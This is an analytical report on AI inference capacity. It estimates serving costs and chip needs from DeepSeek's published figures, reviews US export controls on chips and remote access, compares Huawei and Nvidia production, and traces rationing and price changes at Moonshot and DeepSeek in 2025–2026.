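Benchmarks don't reflect the changing load of a real service, and few companies publish figures for their own services. DeepSeek published them for the 24 hours ending at noon on 28 February 2025, when it was serving V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports totals of 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek already had 56 percent of the input tokens in a cache on disk. The service used an average of 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 chips, and 278 servers at its peak. At night, DeepSeek moved some servers to research and training.

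DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives rates of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second per server. At those rates, the day's input needed about 96 servers and the output about 131. The total of 227 matches the average number of servers DeepSeek reported, so the two rates describe separate groups of machines. Averaged across all the servers, output was about 8,600 tokens per second per server, which is a fairer figure for planning a whole service.

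At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the day of serving cost DeepSeek $87,072, or about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing input. Users got only 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and they describe smaller models and generally shorter tasks than those of 2026 agents.

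### How followers reduce the compute and memory they need

The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic the most. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, about 3 percent. The design does not save memory, since the chips must hold every expert in case a token needs it.

Sparse attention reduces the compute and memory needed for long texts. In V4, most layers alternate between two methods of shrinking the KV cache. One merges the entries for every four tokens into one and reads only the 1,024 merged entries that seem most relevant to the current token. The other merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and reads all the merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first method stores about 250,000 entries per layer and the second about 7,800. Both also keep the entries for the latest 128 tokens unmerged to preserve detail in nearby text.

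DeepSeek estimates that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4-Flash, a smaller model, needs 10 percent of the arithmetic and 7 percent of the cache. In a short conversation, most of the arithmetic comes from the weights. V4-Pro would then need about a third more arithmetic than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. The design therefore greatly reduces the computation and memory needed for long agent tasks, but saves little on ordinary short questions.

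Low-precision weights save memory even on chips that cannot calculate in the same format. The H20 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so Ant Group's engineers stored the experts in four bits and calculated in eight. LMSYS reports that the freed memory let each chip cache 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens, depending on the arrangement. Storing part of the cache more compactly raised the total gain to between 3.9 and 10.1 times. The model still solved 95.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, but such an easy test would probably not reveal small errors that build up over a long task.

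Many providers also run prefill and decode on separate machines, so a company with a mixture of chips can give each stage the kind that suits it. Ant Group's engineers used the 96-gigabyte H20 for prefill, which does not have to keep users' caches for long, and the 141-gigabyte version for decode. Huawei likewise has one version of the Ascend 950 for prefill and another for decode.

Slow connections between chips matter less if the chips can calculate while they wait for data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a program that divides the model's experts into small groups and starts calculating with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this program as with strong alternatives.

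DeepSeek designed its next model to reduce the compute used in prefill, which grows when agents keep feeding new documents and program output to the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 40 layers in which the upper 20 take their long-range cache entries from the output of the twentieth layer. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of the first DeepSeek model's. A million tokens would fill 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 389 gigabytes for that first model.

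In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4.1-Flash base model matched the V4-Pro base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding, at a third of the total size. After post-training, V4.1-Flash still trailed much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge, so a follower cannot use it in place of a frontier model for every task.

Frontier developers can adopt any of these methods, since DeepSeek publishes the papers and much of the code. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists V4.1-Flash running on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, with separate chips for prefill and decode and DeepSeek's own method of speculative decoding. This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic uses the same techniques, and they may have secret equivalents. But if a published method doubles the output of everyone's chips, a company with ten times as many chips as a follower still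 produces ten times as many tokens. The follower gains most when its customers need only a limited amount of work, because halving the compute for that work may bring it within the follower's capacity, whatever the frontier developer does with its own savings.

### A service for a million users

Suppose that a million people each use a million tokens a day. The service has to process a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million per second. Cached input, new input and output place very different demands on chips, so the number of chips depends on the mix:

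chips needed = new input / prefill rate per chip + output / decode rate per chip

The table applies LMSYS's measurements of V4-Pro on the H20 to this volume. The chat service has the mix of input and output tokens that DeepSeek reported in 2025. The agent service has 25 input tokens for every output token, a ratio that Epoch AI considers typical of coding agents, and 80 percent of its input is already in the cache. The prefill rate is 564 tokens per second per chip for chat, from tests with 8,000-token inputs, and 829 for agents, from tests with 32,000-token inputs. The decode rates are 582 for chat and 559 for agents, and at these rates each user gets about 35 tokens per second.

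| Service | Cached input per second | New input per second | Output per second | Prefill chips | Decode chips | Total H20 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.1 million | 4.0 million | 2.5 million | 7,000 | 4,300 | 11,300 |
| Agents, 80% of input cached | 8.9 million | 2.2 million | 0.4 million | 2,700 | 800 | 3,500 |
| Agents, no caching | 0 | 11.1 million | 0.4 million | 13,400 | 800 | 14,200 |

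Caching makes the largest difference. Without it, the agent service would need four times as many chips, nearly all of them for prefill, where the H20 is weakest. The table assumes cached tokens use no resources. This is somewhat too favourable, because the provider still has to store their cache and load it into the chips' memory, and the chips read it during decode.

A real service would need more chips, because demand varies during the day and some machines are always out of use. At 45 to 70 percent of theoretical capacity, the range Tech Buzz China considers realistic for Ascend chips, it would need about 5,000 to 7,800 H20s for agents with caching and 16,000 to 25,000 for chat. DeepSeek's record suggests that these totals are plausible. In February 2025 it handled more than three-quarters of a trillion tokens in a day with about 1,800 H800s, but those chips calculate several times faster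 than the H20, and V3 has less than half as many parameters as V4-Pro.

Serving a trillion tokens a day takes far fewer of the newest chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that it would take roughly 3,300 to 5,200 Ascends. In a test it cites, a rack of 72 GB300s reached 79 billion tokens a day, so about 13 racks, or just over 900 chips, would be enough under those favourable conditions. Epoch AI's model implies just over three GB200 racks, or about 230 chips, for a mix of eight input tokens to one output token without caching. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI's figure is for Kimi K2.6, which is smaller than V4-Pro. Epoch AI also notes that its largest measured runs for Kimi used far fewer chips than a full rack, so its rack figure extrapolates well beyond the data.

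A million tokens a day is also low for someone who works with agents. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day. A million people using agents at that rate would need some 82,000 H20s, even with caching and no allowance for idle time. A developer with a few thousand H20s could offer V4-Pro to a million moderate users, but not to a million people who use agents as heavily as Meta's staff do.

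### Epoch AI's model of a compute crunch

Frontier developers could run short of capacity too. Epoch AI used the Kimi K2.6 model to estimate how many output tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they ran nothing else. The estimate covers chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second |
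|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Making the prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, because each request needs more prefill, attention computation and memory. A system with ample capacity for chat can therefore have too little for agents, which often use long prompts.

Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could easily supply that with short prompts, but with the longest prompts they could meet only the lower end of the range. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while Google's published token counts and the estimated counts for all providers have been growing about tenfold a year. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would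 roughly triple each year.

The comparison is weakest on demand, because if models keep getting smaller, ten times as many tokens might need much less than ten times the compute. The estimate for long prompts may also be too low because it leaves out caching, which cut the number of chips needed by three-quarters in the H20 example.

Signs of scarcity had nevertheless appeared at the frontier by May 2026, when Epoch AI published the model. Anthropic had reduced users' quotas at busy hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models, so that companies keep them for valuable work such as programming and most people use smaller ones. The Chinese laboratories are strong in small, efficient models, so they might gain customers from this shift.

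A shortage of inference compute would be harder on followers when they run large models on long agent tasks. In Epoch AI's model, supply grows because buyers install better Nvidia chips every year. A developer that cannot buy those chips has to expand its capacity through domestic chips, machines rented abroad and better software.

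## How many chips Chinese developers can use

Chinese AI developers get computing power by importing chips legally, buying chips made in China, renting chips in data centres abroad, and obtaining some chips in breach of US export rules. Public estimates of domestic production differ several-fold, and there is no good public estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

### US export rules up to January 2026

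In October 2022, the US government banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The aim, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as its H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. New rules in October 2023 ended legal sales of the H800 and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, closed loopholes in the 2022 rules.

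Since 2023, the rules have rated chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has less than a sixth of that. But TPP does not measure memory speed, and the larger version of the H20 reads its memory about as fast as the much more powerful H200. The 2023 limits therefore slowed prefill much more than decode.

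In December 2024, the US government also restricted exports of all but older types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips. In April 2025, it began requiring a licence to export the H20, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences to resume sales, but the Chinese government then blocked some H20 imports. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips.

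On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the arithmetic speed of the H20. The official text, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Exports must not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

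Few H200s reached China under this policy. The American conditions and Beijing's reluctance to admit Nvidia's chips are both likely reasons, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia grew to serve this demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

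The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted this practice with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, 2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, anywhere in the world. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

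Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the equivalent number of H100s:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 for the H100 or H200, which calculate at the same speed.

Under the threshold, a company can rent fewer of the newest chips than H200s but get more inference from them. McGuire puts the best American chips of late 2025 at about five times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, or roughly 60,000 each. The limit would then be about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, fewer than three full racks. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s on long agent tasks, so 200 GB300s could do the work of 1,600 H200s. That is about twice as much as a company could get by renting H200s up to the limit.

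Chinese developers might also be able to rent several smaller blocks of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each might therefore stay below the threshold. Splitting capacity this way would hinder serving much less than it would hinder a large training run.

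Other parts of the rules limit this option. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS considers a licence already necessary when a Chinese company uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's capacity. A small site with one large Chinese customer could therefore need a licence even below 12 million TPP. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when an intermediary uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

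Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Until then, the rule may have little visible effect on existing services. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so some arrangements may continue.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content, including language models, do not qualify. A large internet company might still benefit indirectly by running its recommender system abroad and keeping its chips in China for language models. Katten warns, however, that the exemption seems to conflict with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

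The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

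### What 750 H100s could do

DeepSeek's published figures for one day in February 2025 give a rough idea of how many tokens a company could process with the chips it may rent without a licence. Scaled down from DeepSeek's roughly 1,800 H800s, the figures imply that 758 H100s could process about 250 billion input tokens and 70 billion output tokens a day.

That is a lot of capacity for testing. In about four hours, the 758 chips could process the 55 billion tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed each model in their main experiment, although the longest single attempts would take more time. A day's capacity would cover about 3,200 runs of The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, at 100 million tokens each.

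The same chips could support only a small public service. They could serve about 320,000 people who each used a million tokens a day, or about 13,000 who each used 24 million, the reported average for Meta's employees. Google's products process more than 300 times as many tokens as these chips could.

These figures are approximate because models and software have changed since 2025. They are also based on answers as slow as DeepSeek's were then, and faster answers would reduce the number of users the chips could serve.

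Renting 758 chips would cost about $13 million a year at the price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip per hour. A Chinese company could probably pay for several times as many, but the data centre or its supplier would need a licence.

### Imported chips

Before the 2025 restrictions, China got most of its AI chips from Nvidia. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter article, cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

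How much these imports matter depends on the kind of work. The table converts the 2024 estimates into H100 equivalents, first by arithmetic speed, which matters most for prefill, and then by memory speed, which matters most for decode.

| Source of chips in 2024 | Estimated number | H100s with the same arithmetic speed | H100s with the same memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia imports, if all were H20s | About 1 million | About 150,000 | More than 1 million |
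| Huawei, lower estimate, all 910Bs | 200,000 | 76,000 | 97,000 |
| Huawei, higher estimate, if all were 910Bs | 507,000 | 193,000 | 246,000 |
| Illicit imports of powerful Nvidia chips | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands |

The first row understates arithmetic speed because it counts each imported H800 as a full H100. Even so, the imported H20s were worth about seven times as much for decode as for prefill. Counting chips by arithmetic speed alone makes China's position in 2024 look considerably worse than it was for serving chat users, whose requests involve relatively more decode.

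The number of smuggled chips is small compared with the legal total, but not negligible. 50,000 smuggled H100s would provide more arithmetic throughput than 300,000 H20s. The number smuggled is also highly uncertain because these sales go unreported. Evidence of newer smuggled chips comes from individual cases. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions the discovery of Nvidia's B300s in a data centre used by China Telecom.

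Legal imports could have grown much larger after the H200 decision. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. But few H200s were delivered, so domestic production became more important.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's processors. Estimates of Huawei's annual output vary widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) gives the highest figure for 2025 but forecasts a steep fall in 2026.

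| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | – | 200,000 | – | – |
| Blablová and Rahman | 200,000 | 400,000 (Huawei's reported target) | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | – | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | – | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

The estimates differ partly because a finished chip combines parts from several places. The main part is the die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and each 910C contains two. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Their total for 2025 includes chips assembled from this stock, whereas the Commerce Department's 200,000 may cover only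 what China could make itself. If so, the two estimates are closer than they appear.

Memory accounts for most of the forecast fall in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. They expected this supply to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs.

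McGuire's figures are scenarios for testing whether Huawei could catch up, so they deliberately allow for high production. They assume that output grows and do not limit it by memory supply. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. This is close to the range Patel and colleagues gave for 2026, but their September figure for 2025 was 805,000.

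Epoch AI tracks quarterly chip sales and gives a margin of error for each manufacturer. It relies on public reporting for the memory speed of less well-documented chips, including Huawei's 910B and 910C. Several estimates of Chinese computing power may therefore draw on some of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

None of the figures in the table is a total for China. Designers other than Huawei also sell AI chips, including Cambricon, whose chips are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance. Counting these designers would raise the estimate of domestic supply, although they compete with Huawei for SMIC's production and for memory.

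The estimates for 2025 still vary widely when converted to arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. At that rate, 200,000 910Cs would equal 120,000 H100s. The higher estimate is 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest presumably 910Bs. Together they would equal about 440,000 H100s.

Even in the high case, Huawei's output would be small compared with Nvidia's. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that its production would grow by 50 percent a year. In the high case, Huawei's chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, the figure would be under 3 percent in 2025 and 1 percent by 2027. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, so these percentages do not directly compare Chinese developers with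 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Huawei's production may still be large relative to its customers' needs. At the rate that Tech Buzz China considers realistic for Ascends, the 500,000 Ascend 950s in McGuire's median case for 2026 could process about 97 to 150 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 107 trillion for Google's products. The comparison is theoretical because Chinese companies also need chips for training, dozens of developers share the supply, and newly made chips take time to install. But it suggests that China could serve a very large number of tokens with output equal to only a few percent of Nvidia's.

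### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the hardest part of the supply to estimate. Import figures for Malaysia or Singapore show how many chips arrive there, but not how many serve Chinese companies, because American companies and local businesses use data centres there too. The estimates of Nvidia's deliveries to China and of Huawei's production both exclude rented chips.

Selling remote computing power to Chinese companies appears to have been a substantial business. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. In November 2026, shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. This suggests that some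 operators depended heavily on Chinese customers.

The same rule makes it harder to replace this capacity with new data centres in the region. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. There is no reliable figure for how much capacity China would lose if every large Chinese tenant lost access.

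### Demand, supply and the number of agents

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese government, reported that demand for computing power rose by 417 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose by 128 percent. If both figures start from the same date, demand grew to 5.2 times its earlier level and supply to 2.3 times, so the ratio of demand to supply more than doubled. The percentages do not show the size of the shortage, which also depends on how much spare capacity there was at the start.

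Worldwide capacity for running agents grew faster than this Chinese supply figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Li's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the index assumes each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on memory size, memory speed and connections between chips as well as on arithmetic.

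Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, provide about 73 percent of the world's capacity to run agents by this measure, but 50 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. At the same peak arithmetic speed, they have about 2.7 times the agent capacity of other chips on average. A developer that cannot obtain Blackwell chips may therefore be further behind in running agents than a comparison of arithmetic speed suggests.

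The index does not account for software quality, and real performance can be much lower than the predicted figure. When Epoch AI checked the index against Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Much of the rapid growth came from the unusually large jump from the H200 to the GB300, which increased capacity per chip eightfold. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Vera Rubin, to provide about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per chip.

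Epoch AI has also estimated how many agents the world's hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They work out how many GB300-equivalent chips this memory could supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip could support. They estimate that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at the same time on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

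This is an estimate of potential capacity. It assumes that developers run agents on chips they might otherwise use to train models or serve other users. Delays in building data centres could postpone the use of these chips, and better models could need more or fewer tokens for the same work.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's can be used to estimate, very roughly, how many agents Chinese developers could run. McGuire's high case for 2027 puts that share at 2 percent. With 2 percent of the capacity, Chinese developers could run about 700,000 to 3.4 million frontier-model agents at once. That would be ample for testing and research, but all their customers would have to share it. The estimate leaves out any chips that Chinese companies may have imported or rented. It also relies on a percentage that compares one year's new production by arithmetic speed, which is at best a proxy for a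 share of the installed hardware.

### How long the shortage may last

McGuire expects the gap to grow. SMIC cannot obtain the best manufacturing equipment and seems unable to make large numbers of chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100. According to Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, Nvidia's best chip will have 17 times the TPP of Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of that year.

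Blablová and Rahman agree that China will remain at least one generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. They emphasize software more than McGuire does, because it is less stable and less well documented for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. They also cite estimates that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with about 90 percent of TSMC's, so each usable SMIC chip costs more to make.

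There is also evidence of faster improvement. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast at arithmetic as the best Chinese chips in 2018, but only three times as fast in 2025. McGuire's ratio of five is larger partly because TPP reflects Nvidia's fast low-precision arithmetic, whereas Blablová and Rahman compared 16-bit speed.

Memory speed has also improved faster in Chinese chips, by about 24 percent a year compared with 13 percent elsewhere. Blablová and Rahman give 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C and 8 for Nvidia's B200, a 2.5-fold difference that would take about ten years to close at those rates. They nonetheless suggest that Chinese chips could catch up as soon as the next generation.

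Huawei's 2026 chips look better for inference than for training. McGuire considers the Ascend 950 series a step backwards because its total processing performance (TPP) is lower than the 910C's. But the 950DT, the version for decode, reads memory at about 4 terabytes per second, a quarter faster than the 910C. For a service that mainly generates long answers, the 950DT could be an improvement despite its slower arithmetic.

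HBM supply will probably matter most over the next few years. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC has the capacity to make millions of Ascend dies and that memory is the bottleneck. Slower, more common types of memory would avoid this bottleneck, but they consider those unsuitable for serving models at scale.

CXMT could relieve this shortage. Patel and colleagues expected it to make almost 15 percent of the world's ordinary memory in 2026. They estimated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half its wafer capacity, once it converted the production lines. Twenty million stacks would be enough for about 2.5 million 910Cs, ten times the number they forecast for 2026. CXMT had already stockpiled years' worth of equipment, and Chinese packaging companies were learning to stack the memory. The main uncertainty is how quickly these companies can make HBM of acceptable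 quality, especially if the United States and its allies restrict more equipment.

Even that increase would leave China far behind in total computing power. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. To match the leaders' service, however, a follower needs only enough capacity for its own customers. Rapid growth in the supply of domestic chips could therefore end rationing for ordinary chat and programming, but leave a shortage for long agent tasks, where demand is growing fastest and Blackwell's advantage is greatest.

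### A follower limited by money

European developers face a different constraint. The remote-access rule does not cover France, where Mistral is based, and Katten writes that data centres in Europe may continue to buy American chips and operate them for ordinary customers. Mistral can therefore rent more capacity whenever it has the money and a provider has chips available.

Based on DeepSeek's 2025 figures, serving a million people who each use a million tokens a day might take about 2,300 H800s and cost about $41 million a year, at $2 per chip per hour. A European company could rent that many chips in one place, but the new rule lets a Chinese company rent only about a third as many without a licence.

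## What users of Chinese models have met with: speed, rationing, price and outside hosts

When a provider runs short of chips, its customers get slower answers, tighter usage limits, closed sign-ups or higher prices. These problems can also have other causes: software faults interrupt services, companies preparing to sell shares raise prices, and a very popular product can overwhelm even a well-supplied company. Following a few Chinese services over time and comparing them with American ones helps distinguish chip shortages from these other causes.

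### Kimi from K2 to K3

Moonshot AI's chatbot, Kimi, has had problems during several surges of demand. In *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*, Jiang describes an early outage that lasted at least two days while Moonshot worked to expand its capacity.

Moonshot admitted in July 2025 that K2 was very slow. Chinese companies had been cut off from new supplies of the H20, their preferred chip for inference, since April, according to Mint. Slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common in Chinese services, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. The complaints about K2 show that it was slow, but not how many tokens per second it produced.

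Capacity became scarce again after Moonshot released K2.5 in early 2026. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that limits on how many tokens customers could use per minute soon tightened. Some business customers made commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to secure priority access. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its current income from regular customers projected over a year, passed $100 million in early March.

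Moonshot released K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company told users that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its chips close to full load, TechNode (2026) reported. The pause applied to consumers, and Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers. It planned to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the company also split its membership into separate plans for general use and programming, to spread computing power more evenly.

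Many users who already had access to K3 found it noticeably slower than the best American models, according to The Korea Times. These are impressions rather than measurements, but one would expect such a large model to be slow on nearly full machines.

The pause alone does not prove a lasting shortage, because Moonshot had misjudged demand, and a company with many more chips could make the same mistake. But the earlier trouble with K2 and K2.5 makes a single bad forecast a less convincing explanation. Demand for K3 also exceeded Moonshot's capacity even though the company charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for the Kimi model it was selling in April.

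Fedasiuk, who had put K3 only weeks behind the frontier, estimated that Moonshot would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of monthly users. As a rough check, the earlier calculations for V4-Pro on H20 chips, rented at $2 per chip per hour, put the cost of serving a million moderate chat users at about $200 million a year. Serving a million people who used agents as heavily as Meta's staff would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Given these figures and K3's larger size, Fedasiuk's estimate is plausible for several million heavy users but probably too high for the same number of occasional ones.

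### DeepSeek V4-Pro and the promised price cut

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and charged up to 12 times as much for it as for the smaller V4-Flash. *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026) reports that the company blamed the higher price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large numbers of Ascend 950 systems.

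The price fell sooner than that. DeepSeek offered a temporary 75 percent discount within days of the launch and declared it permanent on 22 May, without saying whether Huawei's supply had improved. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) describes the cut as an escalation of competition with Chinese and foreign rivals, so DeepSeek had commercial reasons to lower the price whether or not it had more chips.

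The permanent discount lasted less than three months. DeepSeek (2026) announced the full release of V4-Pro on 13 August, with higher prices and a 50 percent reduction outside peak hours. It made the change "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* gives the peak hours as 9 am to noon and 2 to 6 pm Beijing time.

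Four weeks later, DeepSeek stopped running V4-Pro for customers of its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that since 14 September DeepSeek has sent requests for V4-Pro to the smaller V4.1-Flash and charged Flash's lower prices.

The table shows prices in yuan per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of an example agent job with a million input tokens, 97.2 percent of them already cached, and 40,000 output tokens. DeepSeek later reported that cache rate for its live service.

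| Prices from | Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, list price | V4-Pro | 0.10 | 12 | 24 | 1.39 |
| May, "permanent" discount | V4-Pro | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 17 August, peak | V4-Pro | 0.30 | 9 | 27 | 1.62 |
| 17 August, off-peak | V4-Pro | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.81 |
| 14 September, peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 14 September, off-peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 0.21 |

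At peak hours in August, the example job cost more than four times as much as it had in July, and 17 percent more than at the April list price. The average price of output would exceed the original 24 yuan only if more than 78 percent of it fell within the seven peak hours. Cached input cost more than in April at every hour, which mattered most to people running agents.

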